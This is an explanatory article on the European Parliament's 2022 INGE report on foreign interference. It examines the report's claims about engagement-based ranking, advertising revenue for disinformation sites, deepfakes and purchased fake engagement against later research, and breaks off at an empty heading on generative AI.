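# The European Parliament's INGE report on AI, deepfakes, algorithmic amplification and online platforms

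## What was the INGE committee, and what force did its report have?

INGE was a special committee of the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union, that investigated foreign interference in European democracy from September 2020 to March 2022. Its formal title covered foreign interference "in all Democratic Processes in the European Union", including disinformation. The subjects it investigated included cyberattacks, secret party donations and foreign state companies that hire retired ministers. One part of the final report dealt with online platforms: the software that ranks what users see, the advertising that pays for it, deepfakes, fake accounts, and the duties that the largest companies should carry. Parliament adopted the report as a resolution on 9 March 2022. At the time, it was still negotiating the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on the duties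 of online intermediaries, with member state governments.

### Mandate, people and method

On 18 June 2020, Parliament decided to create the committee, which first met on 23 September. Raphaël Glucksmann, a French member of the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D), chaired it. Sandra Kalniete, a Latvian from the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), was rapporteur, the member who drafts the report. Six other political groups each named a shadow rapporteur to follow the draft and argue for changes, according to Parltrack's procedure file, *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union*. Clare Daly, the Irish member who later wrote the dissent, was the shadow rapporteur for The Left.

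Kalniete described the committee's working method in an explanatory statement at the end of the European Parliament's *Report on foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* (2022). Members first diagnosed the problem, then looked for remedies. The chair and the groups' coordinators jointly chose the experts to invite and the six studies to commission, one of which covered disinformation and the regulation of platforms. Five European commissioners appeared, including Thierry Breton (internal market) and Margrethe Vestager (competition). The pandemic ruled out travel for the first year, but members later spent three days in Taiwan, whose handling of Chinese disinformation they came to treat as a model. Kalniete also wrote four working documents, including one on foreign interference through online platforms. The European Parliament's press release on the plenary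 vote, *EU must prepare better to fight off foreign interference and disinformation*, reports about 50 hearings with around 130 experts.

Several of those sessions directly informed the report's passages on platforms. The committee held hearings on fact-checking and social media in October and November 2020. It took evidence on interference through advertising on 13 April 2021, and on technology and the regulation of disinformation more broadly two days later. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube appeared on 10 May 2021 to answer questions about their role in spreading and detecting disinformation. On 2 September 2021 the committee considered how the Commission's DSA proposal could protect democratic processes.

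The report lists these sessions only by title and date, so a reader cannot trace a given claim about platforms back to a company, an academic or a campaigner. Only one factual claim in the 18 recitals (the lettered statements of fact that open a resolution) and 28 numbered paragraphs on platforms has a footnote to outside evidence. That claim is about advertising money that reaches disinformation websites.

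The report also reflects the disclosures of another witness, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked the company's internal research. She spoke on 8 November 2021 at a hearing that Parliament's internal market committee held in association with other committees. Kalniete's draft dated from 18 October, and members tabled their amendments on 22 and 29 November, so there was time to add Haugen's disclosures. The final recitals cite the "Facebook Papers" twice, once on vaccine disinformation and once on the gap between what platforms report about their own efforts and what those efforts achieve.

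### The votes

The committee adopted the report on 25 January 2022 by 25 votes to 8, with 1 abstention. The EPP, S&D, liberal and Green members all voted for it, as did one member of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR). Two members each from the ECR, the far-right Identity and Democracy group (ID), The Left and the members without a group voted against. Five of the nine members who voted against or abstained belonged to parties whose Russian ties the report criticises by name: two from Fidesz and one each from Alternative für Deutschland, Rassemblement National and the Lega.

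Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February, and the plenary voted two weeks later. The result was 552 to 81, with 60 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the EU* gives the split by group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 169 | 3 | 0 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 143 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 101 | 0 | 0 |
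| Greens/EFA | 66 | 3 | 2 |
| ECR (national-conservative) | 43 | 5 | 16 |
| ID (far right) | 1 | 34 | 29 |
| The Left | 19 | 8 | 11 |
| No group | 10 | 28 | 2 |

Only ID and the members without a group gave the text less than half their votes. It is hard to tell how many votes the war changed. The ECR's three committee members split two to one against the text in January, and two-thirds of the group voted for it in March, but three people are a small sample of a group of 64.

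### What the resolution could and could not do

The text is an own-initiative resolution, in which Parliament states a view and makes requests without creating law. In the EU, the Commission proposes legislation, and Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt it. An own-initiative resolution is not part of that process, so platforms had no legal duty to follow it and no court could enforce it. Parliament can make a stronger, formal request for legislation under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which obliges the Commission to give reasons if it declines. INGE instead used Rule 54 of Parliament's rules of procedure, the ordinary route for own-initiative reports.

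The report's paragraphs therefore open with verbs such as "Calls for", "Stresses" and "Deplores", and even a call for "binding EU rules" is not legally binding. The last paragraph instructs Parliament's president to send the text to the Council, the Commission, the EU's foreign policy chief, and the governments and parliaments of the member states. The Commission sent its response on 30 August 2022.

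The resolution could still have influence. The DSA and its sister law on digital markets were still being negotiated, and in paragraph 44 members recommended that the final versions take account of everything in the platform section. Parliament was one of the two legislators negotiating these laws, so members were partly addressing their own negotiators. On sanctions, Glucksmann pointed out in an interview on the day of the vote, B2's *Foreign interference. Russia, China, Qatar… Europe just has to prepare well*, that Josep Borrell, then the foreign policy chief, had announced work on a sanctions mechanism before Parliament voted to ask for one. Glucksmann expected quick action on the recommendations, but said it would obviously not be enough.

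### The platform passages and their terms

Foreign interference through online platforms is one of ten areas the resolution covers. In the committee's version, numbered A9-0022/2022, recitals AD to AU and paragraphs 44 to 71 deal with platforms.

The plenary added two recitals about the war, which changed the numbering. The platform recitals run from AE to AW in the adopted text, P9_TA(2022)0064, whose Polish edition is the European Parliament's *Obce ingerencje we wszystkie procesy demokratyczne w Unii Europejskiej* (2022). The first new recital, near the start, condemns Russian disinformation before and during the invasion. The second, among the platform recitals, records a letter of 27 February 2022 from the prime ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland to the heads of Twitter, Alphabet, YouTube and Meta. They asked the companies to suspend accounts that glorify war crimes,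 strengthen moderation in Russian and Ukrainian, and cut off advertising income for disinformation accounts run by the Russian and Belarusian governments.

The platform recitals otherwise kept their substance, though the committee had found it "impossible" to identify legitimate uses for bought likes and followers, and the Polish text has "almost impossible". Members also accepted a new paragraph after paragraph 1, which should raise the platform paragraph numbers by one, to 45 to 72. They rejected an amendment to paragraph 54, on companies that sell fake engagement, by 584 votes to 90. Recital and paragraph numbers below follow the committee's version.

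In recital H, members defined disinformation as verifiably false or misleading information that someone intentionally creates or spreads to cause harm, to disrupt society by deceiving the public, or to make money. Misinformation is also false but lacks the intent to harm. Outsiders can rarely observe intent, and in recital T members asked for additional terms that describe behaviour instead of content.

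One such term is "inauthentic account", which means an account that misrepresents who runs it. The term covers accounts run by people and by software (bots), even if everything they post is true. A recommender algorithm is the software that chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, sound recording or video that falsely appears authentic.

The DSA defines a "very large online platform" as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population, and places its heaviest duties on these platforms. The INGE report predates the final DSA, and its paragraph 47 refers more loosely to platforms "with a systemic risk to society".

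### The objection from The Left

Daly attached a minority position to the committee report. She accepted that foreign interference is a serious harm, but argued that the most consequential interference in European democracy comes from large concentrations of capital, foreign and European, that shape law-making. She thought the majority had barely noticed this and had instead pursued "a specious narrative of European victimhood". She accused it of inflating the threat from Russia and China, stigmatising dissent from EU foreign policy, and preparing security justifications for limits on free expression. She also wrote that it had relied on experts from "Atlanticist and NATO think tanks".

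The criticism that the report exaggerates has some basis. Paragraph 1 states that interference comes "overwhelmingly" from Russia and China, but members gave no count to support the word. The closest figure is for covert political funding, which totalled more than 300 million US dollars across 33 countries over a decade, with Russian activity in Europe making up half the cases. Members were also more certain about the effects of interference than their own text justifies. Recital D asserts that these attacks affect how citizens vote, while recital CB asks for more research into how interference influenced events such as the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election.

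But the agenda was wider than Daly's account suggests. No hearing title mentions Russia or China, though members discussed the experience of the EU's eastern neighbours in one session and heard from Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the exiled Russian businessman and Kremlin opponent, in another. They also held sessions on party finance, discrimination, and foreign funding of anti-abortion organisations.

The European Parliament's list of hearings names only one individual, Khodorkovsky, so it cannot show whether Daly is right about the experts. The funding figure does give Daly some support, because it comes from the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank devoted to transatlantic ties.

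"Victimhood" describes the text poorly. In recital E, members wrote that foreign actors frequently have help from "political accomplices in the Member States" who gain politically and economically, and that this blurs the line between foreign and domestic interference. Another recital names former heads of government, including Gerhard Schröder and François Fillon, who took posts with Russian companies. But recital E still describes these accomplices as helping foreign actors, so it does not address Daly's claim that Europe's crisis of political legitimacy has material causes of its own. In recital M, members came closer by calling for the causes of society's vulnerabilities to be tackled, but they did not name those causes.

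Her complaint about capital is weakest on platforms. Members wrote in recital AJ that the commercial interests of private companies now shape choices of public importance, and in paragraph 62 they asked the Commission to use competition law to "break up this monopoly" in online advertising. She has a better case on lobbying, because no hearing title mentions European companies' influence on EU law, and recital BY treats lobbying mainly as a channel for foreign governments.

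The report's positions on free expression are in tension. In paragraph 56 members warned against arbitrary removal of legal content, and in paragraph 55 they defended online anonymity. Four paragraphs later they wanted consequences for platforms that fail to comply with a requirement to take down disinformation, much of which is legal.

Daly wrote on behalf of The Left, but half of the group's voting members backed the resolution in plenary. By then, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made it harder to argue that the committee had exaggerated Russian hostility, though it did not show how well Russian social media campaigns work.

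### The successor committees

INGE had asked for a permanent body to follow up its recommendations. Parliament instead created another temporary committee, ING2, the day after the plenary vote, through its *Setting up a special committee on foreign interference in all democratic processes* (2022). Glucksmann told B2 that the first committee had run out of time for its longer-term proposals, including those on the media and the financing of public life. The European Parliament's *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union* records that ING2's own resolution passed on 1 June 2023 by 469 votes to 71, with 75 abstentions.

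A third special committee began work in December 2024, according to Tageblatt's *Die EU will sich vor ausländischer Einflussnahme schützen* (2026). It dealt with the European Democracy Shield, the EU's programme for protecting elections and public debate. The committee adopted its proposals in June 2026. The European Parliament's *Special committee adopts proposals to improve the European Democracy Shield* (2026) lists platform accountability and an EU centre for democratic resilience among them. Gaveas (2026), in *Ευρωκοινοβούλιο*, reported that the full Parliament backed the centre and stricter platform rules in mid-September. INGE had asked for a similar centre four and a half years earlier, in paragraph 12.

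## What did the report say about algorithms and business models, and does the evidence bear it out?

INGE's members argued that platforms spread division because their income depends on attention. The argument is scattered over several recitals. Put in order, it has five steps:

1. Platforms live on advertising, so they compete for users' attention.
2. They design their ranking software to maximise engagement, meaning clicks, reactions, comments, shares and viewing time.
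3. Divisive posts draw more engagement, so the software shows them to more people.
4. Users who see more of this material gradually become more radical, and may vote differently.
5. Foreign governments exploit a system that already rewards divisive material.

Recital AK contains most of this. Recital AJ adds the influence on voting, and recitals AD and AE add the charge that some platforms knowingly profited from amplifying division. In recital AU, members wrote that the algorithms of companies that place adverts on other people's websites cannot distinguish disinformation from normal news.

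Members stated nearly all of this as fact. In recital AK they wrote that certain features are "repeatedly reported" to promote radicalising content, and in the next clause that this "leads to the gradual radicalisation of platform users". Parliament restated the argument in June 2023, again without citing a source, in recital Z of its ING2 resolution, *Foreign interference in all democratic processes in the European Union, including disinformation* (2023).

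### How a ranking formula can favour anger

A typical ranking system predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in various ways, multiplies each probability by a weight, and adds the results. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Guide to a new bus timetable | Attack on a rival party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a share | 1% | 3% |
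| Score if a click counts 1, and a comment or share 10 | 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10 = **0.40** | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = **0.80** |
| Score if all three count 1 | 0.20 + 0.01 + 0.01 = **0.22** | 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.03 = **0.17** |

The attack scores twice as high as the timetable with the first set of weights, but lower with equal weights. The two posts tie when a comment or share is weighted twice as heavily as a click. The formula does not account for what either post says, so engineers who only want more conversation can end up promoting attacks.

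### The evidence from Facebook

Members credited "whistle-blowers" with revealing that platforms knew about the flaws in their algorithms. The obvious one was Frances Haugen, who said at her European Parliament hearing that Facebook's feed had been proven to "amplify division, extremism and polarisation", as EUobserver's *Facebook whistleblower* reported. Recital AD uses almost the same words, but members applied them to "some online platforms" rather than to Facebook alone.

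The documents she leaked are more informative than the recitals. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described them for The Wall Street Journal in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges between friends and family. Facebook scored these "meaningful social interactions", giving one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. It then adjusted the score with multipliers based on how closely the people were connected.

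Press coverage at the time paid a lot of attention to the "angry" emoji. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that the same weight applied to "love", which people used 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Facebook later cut the weight of "angry" to zero. Comments and reshares better explain the trouble that followed.

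Facebook's data scientists concluded that the heavy weighting of reshares made angry voices louder. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

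Hagey and Horwitz also give some support to the charge that Facebook knew of the problem and held back from fixing it. One of Facebook's ranking signals boosted posts that were likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 the company reduced this boost for civic and health topics, after early tests showed that doing so reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed a wider version, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions measure, according to a memo by the team's leader. So Facebook had fixed part of the problem, and in 2021 it began expanding tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares on political posts.

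All of this concerns one company, Facebook. The Polish figure is also a party team's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party has reasons to blame an algorithm for its tone. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms existed.

According to the documents, the 2018 change reduced the time people spent on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but slowed a steep fall in comments. This detail fits the report's account badly because it shows that a company can pursue engagement without keeping people on the platform for longer.

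### Ranking does amplify divisive posts, at least on Twitter

Divisive posts do attract engagement. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an analysis of nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news media and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. This correlation could arise because people choose to follow accounts that post such things, regardless of how the platforms rank posts.

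A better test compares what the algorithm picks with what the same user would otherwise have seen. Milli, Carroll and colleagues ran this test with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025). The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-based timeline, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

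The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (social scientists conventionally call 0.2 a small difference and 0.5 a medium one). Among political tweets alone, the difference was 0.75. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 higher, and participants felt worse about that side after reading them, by 0.17.

Participants did not particularly want this. They rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's American users in general, and the study captured only one moment for each person. The results held when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, label the tweets.

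Later research on the same platform, by then renamed X, is consistent with this. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their personal values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, according to Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026).

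*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts in each user's algorithmic and chronological feeds. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations by 58% and raised the share from political activists by 27%. Conservative posts were 20% more likely to appear in the algorithmic feed, and liberal posts 3% more likely. A 2021 study, published before Elon Musk bought the company, also found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content.

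The fall in news posts partly supports recital AD, where members wrote that platforms encourage extreme opinions "at the expense of fact-based information". The support is only partial because both news organisations and activists can be right or wrong, and entertainment also gained much of the space that news lost. Nearly all the experimental evidence comes from one platform, while recital AK covers social media in general.

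### Radicalisation is much harder to show

For some years the best evidence suggested that algorithmic feeds had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users saw very different content and used the platforms less, but the researchers, who published their results in 2023, detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

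Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off is a poor test of the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned active American users of the platform to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand. Those in this group who moved to the algorithmic feed had more conservative policy priorities than those who stayed, by 0.11 standard deviations. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, by 0.08 standard deviations. Moving users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed none of these attitudes.

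The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. Those who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could explain the Meta result, since most people in that experiment had presumably built their networks under an algorithm. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not observe, which could explain some of the asymmetry.

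Even so, a modest move towards mainstream Republican priorities is a change of opinion rather than radicalisation in the sense of recital AK, whose wording suggests something closer to extremism. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarisation, which is how much people dislike the other party compared with their own.

Milli and colleagues recount studies that found people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests many were looking for such material. Before these studies, critics had long accused YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" to extreme videos.

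Members also wrote that platforms "keep users in like-minded circles". Milli and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that users' own preferences favoured like-minded content more than the engagement-based algorithm did. When they rebuilt each timeline from the tweets that users said they wanted, it contained fewer tweets from the other political side than the engagement-based version.

A 2025 experiment by Piccardi and colleagues is a reason not to dismiss the radicalisation claim altogether. They reported that changing the ranking of posts can change how people feel about their political opponents. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, the experiment used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down X's feed, and this affected polarisation. So the kind of material in a feed matters, even though a seven-week switch between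 X's two standard feeds had no measurable effect on polarisation.

The other reason is that these experiments cannot measure how ranking changes what people and parties post. If a Polish party writes angrier posts because of Facebook's formula, its followers also see those posts in a chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds misses the effect. Experiments in which people stop using a platform altogether avoid some of this problem. One from 2018 found that leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation, though it tested the effect of the whole service, not the algorithm alone.

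### What foreign operations gain

The last step of the argument is plausible but has the least evidence behind it. If ranking rewards whatever provokes a reaction, a foreign government can write provocative posts as easily as a domestic party can, and it can buy fake reactions to increase their reach. But none of the ranking studies above separated out posts produced by foreign governments, so they cannot show how much extra reach ranking gives those posts.

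One result comes close. The X users who moved to the algorithmic feed became more pro-Kremlin in their views of the war in Ukraine, by 0.12 standard deviations. Among them, 41% had a negative view of President Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moscow would welcome this outcome, but the result doesn't show that Moscow caused it. The algorithm was promoting conservative American activists when many of them opposed aid to Ukraine, which would be enough to explain the change.

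### The price of divisive adverts

In paragraph 59, members said that highly targeted adverts with divisive content often cost much less per view than less-targeted adverts with "socially integrative content", but they gave no figures. Haugen had made a similar claim to the British Parliament two weeks before she came to Brussels. According to VideoWeek's *Hateful Ads are “Substantially Cheaper” on Facebook than Positive Ads* (2021), she said that Facebook bases its advert prices partly on how likely users are to engage, and that hateful adverts are "substantially" cheaper because anger is easier to provoke than empathy. She told an Australian Senate inquiry that the difference was five to ten times, citing research she did not name, according to Mumbrella's *Facebook whistleblower tells Senate Inquiry polarising ads are cheaper to run*.

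The mechanism is credible, because an auction that discounts adverts for predicted engagement will discount provocative ones. The size of the discount is less certain. Members also compared adverts that differ in both targeting and tone, so the comparison cannot show which of the two lowers the price.

### The EUR 65 million

In paragraph 62, members expressed alarm that about 1,400 disinformation websites aimed at EU citizens receive EUR 65 million a year in advertising revenue, with five companies paying 97% of it. The source is a March 2020 brief by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), *Ad Tech Fuels Disinformation Sites in Europe*, which gives the sum as 76 million US dollars. GDI, a British non-profit, was developing website ratings for advertising companies to use.

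This money comes through advertising networks, which place adverts automatically on outside websites. The recitals on ranking concern a different business, in which social media companies sell space in their own feeds. GDI left out income earned inside platforms such as Facebook, so the figure can't show whether feeds amplify divisive posts.

GDI could not see the real payments, so it estimated them with a method set out in Global Disinformation Index's *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019):

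- It estimated each site's traffic from its popularity ranking on Alexa, a web-traffic service, using a curve fitted to a small number of sites with known figures.
- It assumed that every thousand page views earned 0.70 dollars. Other estimates ranged from 0.01 to 2.80. At GDI's rate, a site with a million views a month would earn 8,400 dollars a year.
- It recorded which advertising exchanges were bidding for space on each site, and assumed that each bidder was equally likely to win.
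- It scaled up the results from its sample to a larger list of sites.

In paragraph 62, members seem to have attributed the money to only a tenth of the sites it covers. GDI examined about 1,400 sites but, according to an endnote to the European brief, then multiplied the results to represent an estimated 14,000. GDI's main text is ambiguous enough to make this an easy mistake. Spread over 1,400 sites, the total would be about 54,000 dollars each. Over 14,000, it would be about 5,400, which is closer to the average of 11,750 in GDI's worldwide estimate.

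The 97% is also an estimate. GDI attributed $48 million to Google, $13 million to the French company Criteo, $7 million to Taboola, $5 million to OpenX and $1 million to Xandr, assuming that all bidders win equally often. GDI called its totals conservative, but they are best read as a rough indication of scale because the price per view could plausibly be four times higher or many times lower.

GDI's screenshots show that adverts were reaching such sites. Xandr had placed an advert for the furniture retailer Made.com on the Polish edition of Sputnik, the Russian state outlet, beside a story about an American "cult of Nazi collaborators". Google had placed one for Amnesty International on NewsFront, next to a claim that the US was blaming Russia for the coronavirus. This is the most direct evidence that outlets spreading pro-Kremlin disinformation gained from the advertising system, although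 a state-funded outlet like Sputnik hardly depends on the income.

Misinformation sites continued to carry advertising after the report. According to *Before & After* (2024), a study of the EU's strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation, advertising networks withdrew mostly from misinformation sites with very few visitors. Major networks still placed adverts on almost 400 sites in the study's dataset.

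Members wanted advertisers to have the right to know where their adverts appear, and a mediation process for getting refunds when those adverts appear on disinformation sites. Both would help with the problem GDI documented, but it is less clear that breaking up the "monopoly" would. In GDI's 2019 sample, Criteo, a much smaller company than Google, supplied 22% of the revenue of disinformation sites but only 1% of the revenue of reputable news sites. More competition could mean more companies willing to serve the sites that Google drops.

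### Changing the ranking

The most sweeping demand in paragraph 59 is to end business models that keep people on platforms longer by showing them engaging content. Members did not say how the services should be funded instead. Time spent is also the wrong target if the aim is to reduce anger, since Facebook's 2018 change reduced time spent but increased anger.

The other requests concern how platforms should rank content. Members wanted human moderators and an outside auditor to ensure that algorithms do not promote extremist or radicalising content. They wanted users to see a range of perspectives, and platforms to favour "facts and science-based content" on subjects such as public health and climate change. In paragraph 60 they asked platforms to stop pushing "divisive and anger-inducing content", and in paragraph 61 they asked for better testing of algorithms and a systematic review of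 their effects on public debate.

Someone would have to decide what counts as fact and what counts as divisive. Members had written that advertising algorithms cannot distinguish disinformation from news, so the judgement would fall to moderators and auditors working under pressure from companies and governments. Anger is also an unreliable sign of manipulation, because reports of Russian war crimes in Ukraine and well-founded accusations of corruption make people angry too. A rule against posts that provoke anger could make both harder to find.

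Platforms already decide what people see, and they can change how they rank posts without ruling on what is true. In the invented example, changing two weights was enough to put the timetable above the attack. Facebook's 2020 change worked similarly. Facebook had to identify posts about civic and health topics, but it did not have to judge whether each one was accurate, and less false content spread.

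Milli and colleagues also tested ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. Anger, partisanship and hostility all fell compared with the engagement-based timeline. But the improvement came mostly from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This ranking would satisfy paragraph 60 but reduce the plurality members wanted in paragraph 59. A variant that used hostility to break ties between equally wanted tweets avoided the problem, though a person or software has to judge what is hostile. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, so a platform with thousands to choose from might do better.

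Such changes could achieve much of what members wanted done about anger without anyone having to decide what is true. They would not let platforms favour science-based content, because adjusting the weights for clicks and comments cannot identify which content is science-based.

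## What did the report say about deepfakes, bots and fake accounts?

The INGE report discusses fake accounts much more than AI-generated content in its passages on platforms. Deepfakes get one recital and one paragraph. In recital J, the report says that foreign interference relies on "widespread use of artificial intelligence" and is becoming harder to attribute, but it gives no example. In recital AB, it presents AI as a defence and names the Lithuanian tool Debunk.eu, which it says could help detect attacks.

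The INGE report said in recital AL that cheap, simple software is making deepfakes easier to produce, and called their spread "an exponentially increasing problem". In paragraph 53 it asked for visible labels on deepfakes and matching information in each file's metadata (data stored with an image or recording, such as its date and origin). The metadata would help researchers and fact-checkers trace a deepfake. The report also welcomed work on watermarks and authenticity standards.

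The INGE report was probably right that deepfakes would become more common. Euronews (2025) reported a forecast by Parliament that people would share 8 million deepfakes in the EU in 2025, up from 500,000 in 2023. At that rate, the number doubles every six months. But two figures cannot show whether growth is exponential, and the 2025 figure is a prediction. The total also doesn't separate political deepfakes from jokes, fraud or pornography.

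### The 90/10 figure

Recital AL also states that 90% of research goes into developing deepfakes and only 10% into detecting them. Members gave no source for the figure. It may have come from a joint hearing involving INGE where a panel discussed deepfakes, but that is a guess. The Polish news site Miedziowe Fakty covered the hearing.

It is also unclear what the percentages measure, and counting papers, money or researchers could each give a different split. Some work involves both generation and detection, because people who build detectors often generate fakes to train them on. General research on image generation also makes deepfakes more convincing, even when that isn't its aim. An imbalance is plausible because the market for generating images and voices is much larger than the market for detecting fakes, but the 90/10 split is not usable as a measurement.

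### Likes and followers for sale

Recital AG of the INGE report says that many vendors registered in the EU sell fake likes, followers, comments and shares to anyone who wants to look popular. Customers can use them to manipulate elections, promote scams or defraud advertisers.

Members could not identify legitimate uses for these services, but in paragraph 54 they asked only for the vendors to be regulated, after a "thorough assessment" of the risks. They did not explain why they didn't ask for a ban.

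Since 2019, the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, has bought fake engagement and recorded how much of it the platforms remove. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test. Between September and November 2025, the researchers published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from ten vendors. They received 37,814 likes, 17,553 comments, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, and identified 30,011 fake accounts behind them.

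This engagement was cheap, though its exact cost is uncertain. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give its price as €252, but they give the same figure for a separate test with adverts, whose itemised costs add up to €251. Fake Instagram accounts sold for about one euro cent each, and €10 bought 156,000 views on X.

| Platform | Fake engagement still online after four weeks: 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Fake accounts gone after five weeks: 2025 |
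|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 83% | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 92% | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | 85% | almost 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| Facebook | 99% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 96% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | 100% | 55% |

TikTok has two figures for 2025 because the study's text and table give different numbers. Bluesky removed more than half the fake accounts, but all the engagement the researchers had bought there was still online.

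Platforms have improved since INGE's report. On average, they removed 50.4% of the fake accounts in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. Without the Russian network VKontakte, which removed 96%, the 2025 average is about 43%. Vendors also delivered only 76.5% of orders within three days, down from about 96%.

User reports had little effect, and no platform removed more than a quarter of the fake accounts that the researchers reported. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts that the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the other posts.

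The study reveals less about who the vendors and their customers are. The researchers labelled two of the ten vendors "IT" and "EST", but warned that the labels may not match a vendor's real location or legal identity. They paid in cryptocurrency and could trace only four of ten payments from end to end. One vendor, labelled as Russian, had received an estimated 265,261 US dollars in two years.

Members also asserted in recital AG that Russia and China use such tools "on a massive scale" to influence European debate. The purchase experiments do not show this. Bay and Fredheim, who ran an early round, estimated that more than 90% of purchased engagement was for commercial purposes, although up to four in five of the accounts used for manipulation on Facebook had also engaged with political content to some extent.

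In 2025 the accounts still mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and products, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that political material was increasing. Accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok amplified praise of China's armed forces. Others reposted criticism of the DSA on X, or followed critics of Donald Trump on Bluesky. This range suggests the vendors serve many customers with different aims. The researchers could not establish who, if anyone, had paid for the political posts.

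### Removing fake accounts without exposing real people

In paragraph 47, members wanted platforms to use labels that show "the true authors behind accounts". They also asked platforms to limit the reach of accounts that regularly spread disinformation, and to suspend inauthentic accounts that take part in coordinated interference. They wanted platforms to delete such accounts only if necessary and under clear legislation. In paragraph 60, members said algorithms should stop boosting posts from inauthentic accounts that spread foreign manipulation.

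These requests are hard to reconcile with paragraph 55, where members called anonymity crucial for journalists, activists, whistle-blowers and opponents of autocratic regimes. A label with the true author's name would expose a Russian agent posing as a German pensioner, but it would also let the Belarusian government identify a dissident who fled the country and posts under a false name. Members also wanted to allow satirical accounts, and a parody of a politician deliberately misrepresents its author.

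The compromise in paragraph 55 was to ask for a real identity only from people and organisations that want to advertise, which protects the anonymity of dissidents who don't buy adverts. But paragraph 47 has no such limit, and in recital AE members complained that platforms lack proper procedures to verify identity, without specifying whose identity they meant. Paragraph 47 would be compatible with anonymity if members meant labels for state media and government accounts, but they did not say so.

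Checks on advertisers would also miss a lot of manipulation. Fake likes and comments work on ordinary posts, which have no advertiser to identify. Even for adverts, the Riga researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta's platforms, TikTok and YouTube. They spent €130 on adverts from fake accounts and got 206,234 views. For another €121, vendors added 17,442 fake comments. Facebook and TikTok stopped almost all the fake comments on adverts, while Instagram received more than three times the number ordered.

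Platforms could verify every user's identity privately and still let people post under pseudonyms. But a leak would then reveal their names, and members warned in recital AH that leaks happen repeatedly.

Members also supported looking for coordination, which is a better approach. A platform can suspend thousands of accounts that like the same obscure posts within an hour without learning anyone's name. Most parody accounts would be safe because they act alone. Genuine activists who organise to post together might be suspended too, so the appeal procedures that members requested in paragraph 57 matter.

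### What generative AI changed

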